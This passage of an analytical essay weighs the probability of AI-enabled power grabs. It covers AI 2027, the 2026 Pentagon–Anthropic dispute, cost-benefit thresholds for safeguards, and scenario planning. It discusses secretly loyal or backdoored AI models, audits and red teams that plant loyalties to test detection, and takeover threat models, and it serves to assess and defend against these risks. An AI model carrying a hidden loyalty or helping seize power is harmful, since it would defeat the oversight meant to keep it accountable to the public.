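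The political steps come later in the story. In *AI 2027*, the Defense Department starts to expand its contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026, and an official first mentions nationalising the company in February 2027. A committee of officials and company leaders takes charge that October. In the ending where people slow AI down, the president forces rival projects to hand most of their computing power to OpenBrain in November, and some of the people in charge then start to fantasise about taking over the world. Of these steps, only the expanded contracts were due by early December 2026. *AI 2027* also warns that its forecast is much less grounded after 2026.

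Kokotajlo's record before *AI 2027* has the same gap. In 2021 he published a scenario that correctly predicted sweeping American controls on chip exports and several technical developments, although it got many other things wrong. Predicting the export controls was a success in political forecasting, but the scenario ended before AI or anyone else seized power, so it can't show how well he predicts power grabs.

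Accurate forecasts of AI progress still matter, because every route to an AI power grab requires capable AI. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives by 2035, and a 10% chance of a power grab if it does. The overall risk is 3%. If the reader raises the 30% to 60% because of the authors' forecasting record, the risk doubles to 6%. But the record gives the reader no reason to change the 10%, the figure that critics of power-grab scenarios mostly dispute.

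### The government against Anthropic

One political dispute in 2026 bears on that figure. Anthropic had supplied its AI system, Claude, to the Defense Department under terms that ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on a court's opinion. In January Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, ordered it to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused. On 3 March he formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply-chain risk. The department then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

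Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against the government. She found that it had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it, and had no basis it could state for believing that the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, said that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

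Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, since it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute can be read as a state disciplining a company. Hegseth acted within a week of the refusal. The legal blog Notice & Comment points out that he used a rarely invoked security law when the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement. This supports nonplus's view that company leaders would have trouble getting past their own government. Officials and judges also worried about what a supplier might build into its AI. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental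 black box" at the hearing in May. An AI with a secret loyalty would be harder to sell to people with this worry.

But Anthropic was open about its restrictions. A chief executive like Kastner's would have accepted "any lawful use" immediately and kept his plans to himself. The government punished open refusal, so its response gives little evidence that officials would catch a company that pretended to comply.

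The dispute also seems to match the start of Forethought's military example, in which officials seek unrestricted use of AI. A supplier that can refuse is a check on the head of state, and other suppliers may now be less willing to refuse. Anthropic made this argument when it asked for the rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The courts may also be a weaker check in wartime. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, partly because it was reluctant to manage the department's choice of AI suppliers during an active military conflict.

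A government with no wish to stay in power illegally might also object to a contractor deciding what its armed forces can do. "Any lawful use" excludes illegal orders, at least on paper. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for the disputed purposes. Judge Lin's decision also shows that at least one court was willing to rule against the executive.

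All of this makes the dispute weak evidence. Suppose such a clash had a 60% chance of happening in a country whose leader would later seize power with AI, and a 40% chance in any other country. Someone who had put the risk of such a seizure at 10% should then raise it to about 14%. They might also slightly lower their estimate for company leaders, and the total risk would hardly change. Anyone who later describes the dispute as a coup that nearly happened will be using the first of Tetlock's excuses, unless they said beforehand what a near miss would look like.

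### The challenge to write a likelier story

Kokotajlo has proposed a different test, in which critics try to offer a more plausible story. In an online discussion of the economist Robin Hanson, who doubts that AI systems would stage a coup, Kokotajlo wanted Hanson to read the 2021 scenario, identify what seemed implausible and suggest something better. The two could then continue the revised story to the point where AI might seize power. If Hanson still found a coup unlikely, Kokotajlo challenged him to write an equally detailed story that he found more plausible, which Kokotajlo would then criticise. *AI 2027* likewise invites readers to write their own version from the point where they think it first goes wrong, with prizes planned for the best ones.

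The challenge is a fair reply to someone who rejects a scenario *only* because it is detailed, because any equally detailed account of the next ten years is very improbable, including one in which nothing much happens. The method can also identify the step that people disagree about. In the same discussion, a sceptic said he could believe that AI systems would become powerful, but not that they would naturally form a coalition against people.

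But a critic can lose the challenge and still be right, because the challenge compares individual stories and the critic's claim is about the total chance of a power grab. Suppose that chance is 5%, divided equally among five detailed stories, and the other 95% is divided equally among 190 stories without a power grab. Each power-grab story then has a 1% chance and each of the others has a 0.5% chance. Every power-grab story is twice as likely as any story the critic could write, even though the total chance of a power grab is only 5%.

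A critic also shouldn't have to show exactly how a plot would fail, since it could fail in many ways. A fairer approach would be for both sides to give probabilities for the same steps. A defender might say that testers have an 80% chance of missing a secret loyalty and a critic might say 20%, and each would then have to give reasons. A critic who puts the overall risk at 0.1% has as much to explain as a defender who puts it at 10%, because both are making claims about its size.

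### Signs to watch for

Researchers could gather evidence on the dispute about testers before anyone attempts a coup. They could deliberately give some AI systems secret loyalties and measure how many of those loyalties other teams find. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of being secretly loyal to someone, and the tests never raise a false alarm. A test that finds nothing lowers that chance to about 0.5% if testers find 90% of planted loyalties, but only to about 4% if they find 20%. A real plotter might hide a loyalty better than the researchers did, so these figures are probably too reassuring. Even so, knowing how often testers succeed would make a clean result much more informative.

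Other steps would leave visible signs too. *AI 2027* describes safeguards that an outsider could check for, such as requiring a whole committee to approve changes to an AI's goals and letting every member read what the others have asked the AI. The signs below will work as tests only if critics and defenders say in advance how much each sign would change their estimates.

| Step in a power grab | Sign of higher risk | Sign of lower risk |
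|---|---|---|
| One project gets far ahead | The leading American company's advantage grows to six months or more | Several companies stay within two months of one another |
| The government merges rival projects | One person controls the merged project | Officials, companies and legislators share control and can read one another's requests to the AI |
| Someone installs a secret loyalty | Testers miss most planted loyalties | Independent testers find nearly all of them |
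| The armed forces adopt AI that obeys one person | Contracts or training rules put a leader's orders above the law | Military AI refuses illegal orders in tests run by outsiders |
| Robots replace soldiers | Whole combat units can operate without human crews | Most weapons still need people to operate them |
| Courts fail to restrain the leader | The government defies a final ruling on its use of AI | The government loses such a case and obeys |

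## Planning when the probability is disputed

Tests for planted loyalties may eventually narrow the dispute about how likely an AI power grab is, but companies and governments have to choose their safeguards before then. They don't need to agree on a probability if a safeguard costs little compared with the value of what it protects.

A measure is worth taking when the reduction in probability, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the cost. If *p* is the probability of a power grab without the measure, *r* the share of that risk the measure removes, *L* the loss and *C* the cost, the condition is

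*r* × *p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose a measure would cut the risk of an AI power grab by a fifth. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, it removes two percentage points, so it is worthwhile if the loss from a power grab would be more than 50 times the cost of the measure. For someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, it removes 0.02 points, so the loss would have to be more than 5,000 times the cost. These two people disagree about the risk by a factor of a hundred, but they will make the same decision unless the loss is between 50 and 5,000 times the cost.

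Applying the rule requires a value for losing a democracy. One year of American economic output, roughly $30 trillion, is a fairly modest choice. The measure is then worthwhile if the risk is above the break-even probability, *C* / (*r* × *L*).

| Cost of a measure that cuts the risk by a fifth | Break-even probability | If the risk is 10% | If the risk is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.017% | Worth taking | Worth taking |
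| $60 billion | 1% | Worth taking | Not worth taking |
| $1 trillion | 17% | Not worth taking | Not worth taking |

The dispute over probability changes the decision only for the $60 billion measure, but other disagreements can matter just as much. Someone who thinks the measure would remove 2% of the risk instead of 20% should multiply every break-even probability by ten, and someone who values democracy at ten years of output should divide each one by ten.

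A low estimate can even be a reason to adopt a safeguard. A reader made a similar point about *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, people would probably try to divert it. That lowers the overall risk, but it doesn't mean that nobody needs to prepare. Likewise, suppose a forecaster puts the risk of a power grab at 6% without audits of AI systems and 1% with them, and sees an 80% chance that companies will adopt audits. The forecaster's overall estimate is only 2%, but audits would reduce the risk by five percentage points.

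### Stories that test a plan

Some planners use scenarios without giving them probabilities. In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, began telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. The writer Leo Rosten suggested calling them "scenarios", according to *The man who saw the future* in strategy+business. Kahn used them to persuade the US Air Force that different paths to a nuclear war could have very different outcomes. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014) explains that Kahn saw no use for probabilities in these stories, which he stressed were hypothetical.

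The oil company Shell adapted the method in the early 1970s. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes how his planning team showed managers six scenarios in September 1972. In three of them, the oil-producing countries held back supply from about 1975 and prices rose sharply. In the other three, the world somehow had enough oil, as most managers expected.

One of the comfortable scenarios became known as "three miracles". Shell's exploration staff gave each oil region a 30% chance of yielding the reserves the scenario required, but saw only a very small chance that all of them would. The producing countries would also have to drain their reserves to suit their customers, and no war or accident could interrupt supply. Shell's planners thus applied the objection about too many steps to business as usual.

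A defender of power-grab scenarios could likewise list everything that has to go right to avoid a power grab. But the comparison with oil is imperfect, because Shell's comfortable future needed all three miracles, whereas a single good safeguard might be enough to stop a plotter.

In 1973 the team added "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late. These showed how much Shell would regret preparing too early. An AI company could likewise ask how much it would regret separating the staff who train its systems from the staff who test them. If AI able to support a coup arrived 15 years later than expected, the company would have lost some productivity. A government that had merged all its AI companies into one project to guard against the same threat would probably have far more to regret.

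The price of oil rose from about $2 a barrel to $13 by 1975, and strategy+business credits the scenarios with helping Shell do better than its rivals. But Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres had acted on them. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, add that the method became established at Shell only after training, coordination and a redesign of its whole planning system.

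Harvard Business Review (2013) says that Shell's kind of scenario planning was never really about predicting the future. That is a better description of the method's purpose than of its most famous success. Wack's team thought in 1972 that a disruption was the most likely outcome, and by 1973 they considered it certain, though they didn't know when it would come, how far prices would rise or how the countries and companies involved would react. The case is therefore little evidence on whether planning for something improbable is worthwhile. Tetlock also found that exercises of this kind can inflate people's probabilities, so planners should use them to test plans and get their probability estimates from other sources.

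A current example is the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, which gives policymakers five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and whether one dominant actor or many competitors develop it. Parts of the slowest scenario, in which progress levels off in 2026, are already out of date, but a set of contrasting scenarios is still useful when one turns out to be wrong.

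A planner can use three of the endings to test a proposal to share advanced AI widely. In one, a few firms control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them, and wider access would help. In another, outsiders remove the safeguards from a freely available model, and criminals use it for a wave of hacking. The third starts with an intelligence explosion. The president becomes uneasy about the leading company's growing power and asks it to release its best system. A Chinese rival then lets anyone download its models, and terrorists use one to make a virus.

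Giving everyone the most dangerous capabilities works badly in two of these three stories. Giving them instead to auditors, legislators and several government bodies works better across the three. Comparing the options this way improves the proposal, and no one has to estimate how likely each story is.

### Imagining too little and too much

People who argue for this sort of planning usually cite the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report. The Commission concluded that the most important failure before the attacks was one of imagination, and it urged the government to routinely imagine such attacks.

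Some people had imagined something similar. A man arrested in the Philippines in 1995 had talked of crashing a plane into CIA headquarters. But the intelligence agencies hadn't worked out what warning signs such a plot would produce or how to defend against it. The case is also easier to make in hindsight.

After the attacks, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors, which hinder almost any hijacker, whatever the plan. In 2008 Mark Stewart and John Mueller estimated that the doors cost about $40 million a year and judged them far better value than air marshals, who cost about $900 million. But the doors can also protect an attacker who is already inside the cockpit. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out and flew into a mountain, killing 150 people. An AI company could make the same mistake if it guarded its best systems from spies by letting only a few executives use them.

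Worst-case planning did more direct harm in 1976. A soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu, and health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The US government set out to vaccinate the whole population and reached more than 40 million people before it stopped in December. The pandemic never came, but the vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or more than 400 cases in all. The syndrome can paralyse and sometimes kill.

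Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the 1976 US swine flu vaccination programme for the government in 1978, criticised officials for deciding to make the vaccine and to use it at the same time. Officials could have stockpiled it and waited to see whether the virus spread. Governments could similarly develop AI audits now and delay drastic steps, such as taking over AI companies, until agreed warning signs appear.

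### Forethought's measures

Forethought proposes eight rules for the legitimate use of AI, along with audits, security measures and ways to share power. It describes two rules as cross-cutting: AI systems should follow the law, and many people should have access to AI that is good at strategy and general intellectual work. It matches each of the other six to one route. The table assesses some of the main proposals.

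| Measure | Where it would help | Benefit if nobody plots | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI refuses to break the law | Most routes | Less crime and official abuse | Some steps towards a coup are legal |
| Several bodies have access to AI for strategy | Most routes | Better oversight of government | Some capabilities are dangerous to share |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Company leaders, corrupt officials and foreign spies | Auditors may also find misaligned goals | Auditors need very deep access |
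| Nobody commands enough robots for a coup | Military coups | Protection against a mistaken order | Slower decisions in war |
| Government oversight of AI weapons research | A secret private force | Fewer dangerous weapons | Officials may be the plotters |

To check a model for secret loyalties, Forethought wants auditors not only to question the finished system but also to examine its internal workings, its training data, and the code behind both the data and the training, including the record of changes to that code. Developers would also take a digital fingerprint of each model straight after training and store it in several places, so that later tampering would show. A "red team" of testers would try to plant a secret loyalty to test the defences.

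The route estimates from nonplus give a rough idea of how much such audits could achieve. If the audits halved the 8% that involves company leaders and did nothing else, the total would fall from 23% to 19%, or by about a sixth. They might do more by also hindering partnerships between a company and a head of government. Rules about who commands military AI could matter more because they apply directly to heads of government, but heads of government are also best placed to abolish them.

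The measures do little about one of the two largest routes, in which an autocracy overtakes the democracies. Forethought designed them for democracies, and any measure that slowed a democracy's AI development could make that route more likely.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but thinks they could bring the risk down to very low levels if work starts now. It argues that a leader acting alone cannot remove some of them, that the others become harder to remove once well established, and that a leader may never consider a coup without a clear opportunity. These points are sensible, but any estimate of a safeguard's benefit has to include the chance that a leader removes it. If a measure would halve the risk but a plotter has a 60% chance of disabling it, it removes only 20% of the risk.

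Forethought had particular hopes for contracts in which companies limit how governments use their AI. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that a government may punish a company for insisting on such limits. That makes safeguards such as legislation or a divided chain of command look more valuable by comparison, because they don't depend on one supplier's willingness to refuse.

Forethought also advises against merging AI development into a single national project unless other risks make this necessary. The probabilities matter a great deal here, because a single project might make it easier to slow down and solve alignment. Suppose keeping the companies separate lowers the risk of a power grab from 5% to 4% but raises the risk of AI takeover from 5% to 7%. The policy would then do harm even if it had no other drawbacks. If it instead lowered the first risk by two points and raised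 the second by one, it would do good. Audits don't involve this trade-off, since a method that finds secret loyalties may also find an AI's own hidden goals.

### Numbers too unreliable for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, and an astronomer can combine counts of small asteroid impacts with physics. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable cases and no reliable theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor call their probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

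A good forecasting record on other questions wouldn't show whose estimate to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second could overstate the probability of rare dangers ten-thousandfold. Yet telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

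They accept that companies and researchers may find such forecasts useful, but object to governments using the forecasts to restrict people's freedom, because a liberal state owes the public a justification that reasonable people couldn't simply reject. Restricting the free release of AI models, for example, harms people who would have used them.

Most of this applies to power grabs too, although past coups offer a somewhat closer comparison. The objection is strong against any expensive restriction that would be justified if the risk were 10% but not if it were 0.1%, and much weaker against a measure that breaks even at a risk of 0.017%.

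Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The audits and the rule about obeying the law could meet that standard. One reader replied that policies should also help if the risk is high, and that people who distrust all the estimates can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. The essay puts the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom. That is a good principle for laws that bind the public, but it is a weaker argument against rules about what a president can order robots to do, because those rules protect the public's freedom.

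A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to act. If it rejects the $60 billion measure in the table but accepts the other figures, it is acting as if the risk were below 1%. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, which a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus wrote in reply to the essay, argues that stated probabilities at least let others check who tends to be right, and that they work well alongside scenario planning.

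### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

The cost-benefit rule fails if people can assume the loss is as large as they like. Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite happiness makes it rational to believe in God. People could reason the same way about a lasting dictatorship, because it might harm everyone who will ever live.

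Suppose someone sets the loss at a billion times America's annual output. Spending a full year's output would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by just over one in a billion. Nobody could know that a policy had such a small effect, or even whether it lowered or raised the risk. The same reasoning could justify both merging the AI companies and keeping them apart.

Ignoring all tiny probabilities doesn't fully solve the problem, as the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. Someone could trade a certain benefit for a 99.9% chance of a vastly greater one, then repeat the trade. Each trade seems reasonable, but after 10,000 of them the chance of getting anything is about 0.005%. Stopping at any point means turning down an enormous gain to avoid a very slight extra risk.

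Officials can make decisions about AI power grabs without solving this puzzle. The disputed estimates mostly run from a fraction of a percent to about 20%, and households insure against fires at risks well under 1% a year. The table also values the loss at a single year's output. A measure justified by a loss of that size doesn't need an argument about trillions of future people, and officials should be suspicious of any measure that does.

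### Attention to present harms

Money and attention spent on planning for power grabs can't go to the harm AI is already doing. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, says the problems of AI development are widespread and multiplying, but that none of them involves "a digital demon that kills us all". The Carnegie Endowment (2023) warns that speculative claims about superintelligence could divert resources from more certain problems, encourage risky policies and exclude important voices from the debate.

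These critics' point about resources still holds here, though they were writing about superintelligence and extinction, which are less familiar dangers than a president who misuses AI. If $1 billion spent on today's problems would do $3 billion of good, spending it on preventing power grabs effectively costs $3 billion. At a risk of 0.1%, the loss would have to exceed $15 trillion, instead of $5 trillion, to justify the spending. The first measure in the table would still pass, but by a smaller margin.

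The diversion has probably been small so far, since 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people who work on AI-driven power concentration. Some of their work could also reduce present harms. A rule that government AI can't serve a party's interests would help people whom officials target today. But audits for secret loyalties would do little for someone refused a loan by a biased program, so defenders shouldn't claim that work on power grabs always helps with present harms.

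The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, also by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies, drastic attempts to control superintelligence will make AI's ordinary harms, such as inequality, much worse. Forethought's proposals mostly try to spread power, so they are less open to this objection than a policy of letting only a few licensed companies build advanced AI.

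### Ideas for plotters and fuel for a race

A scenario detailed enough to help defenders could also help someone planning to seize power. 80,000 Hours warns that badly executed plans to reduce power concentration could backfire. For now, it advises most people to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly.

How much a published story helps a plotter depends on what he already knows. The head of an AI company could ask his own best system for a plan, as the plotters do in both Kastner's and Forethought's stories, so publication would teach him little. It may teach his board, the auditors and Congress much more. This reply is weaker if the plotter is a less well-placed official who had never thought of using AI this way. Writers can reduce the danger by explaining which safeguard a plot would defeat and leaving out the technical steps, much as security researchers often report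 a flaw to a software company before publishing the details.

Scenarios might also encourage countries to race for powerful AI. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* criticises stories about this competition, and says that the national security fears in *AI 2027* are widely shared among defence intellectuals. Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, examines the assumption that security agencies will soon take a leading role in AI. Officials who read that AI will give one country a decisive advantage may decide to get it first. They might then rush to deploy military AI, which is what leads to the problem in Forethought's example of robots with conflicting orders.

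Nobody has measured whether scenarios have this effect, and governments had reasons to compete over AI without them. The effect probably depends on who the villain is. A story in which a foreign rival wins gives readers a reason to support faster AI development, while one in which their own leaders turn the army against the constitution gives them a reason to check who controls the army.

### Persuading officials

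Steckler thinks dramatic scenarios could backfire because policymakers and national security professionals are likely to dismiss them. He advises campaigners to focus on the dangers that poorly controlled military AI already poses, which are easier to explain to officials. Many of the solutions would also reduce the more speculative risks. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* also observes that policymakers tend to dismiss worries about AI and human extinction.

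Some officials do take part in scenario exercises. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarises a workshop that Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* tells national security leaders to be ready to adapt their plans whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI's prospects. But an exercise for people who chose to attend doesn't show that a frightening story would persuade a sceptical general.

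Wack always included a scenario without surprises at Shell, although such scenarios rarely come true, because managers who saw only unfamiliar futures would feel threatened and reject them all. Planners could likewise begin a briefing on military AI with an ordinary mistake, such as a drone receiving conflicting orders, and then ask what would happen if one of those orders were an illegal one from the commander-in-chief.

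Steckler's advice works well for measures that the armed forces already need, such as testing AI weapons and settling who can command them, but less well for safeguards against the people at the top. An official can support better security against foreign hackers without asking whether it would stop the company's own chief executive, or whether the president should be able to switch it off. Somebody eventually has to raise the possibility that a leader is the threat, and a short story about a plausible leader may be the clearest way to do it.
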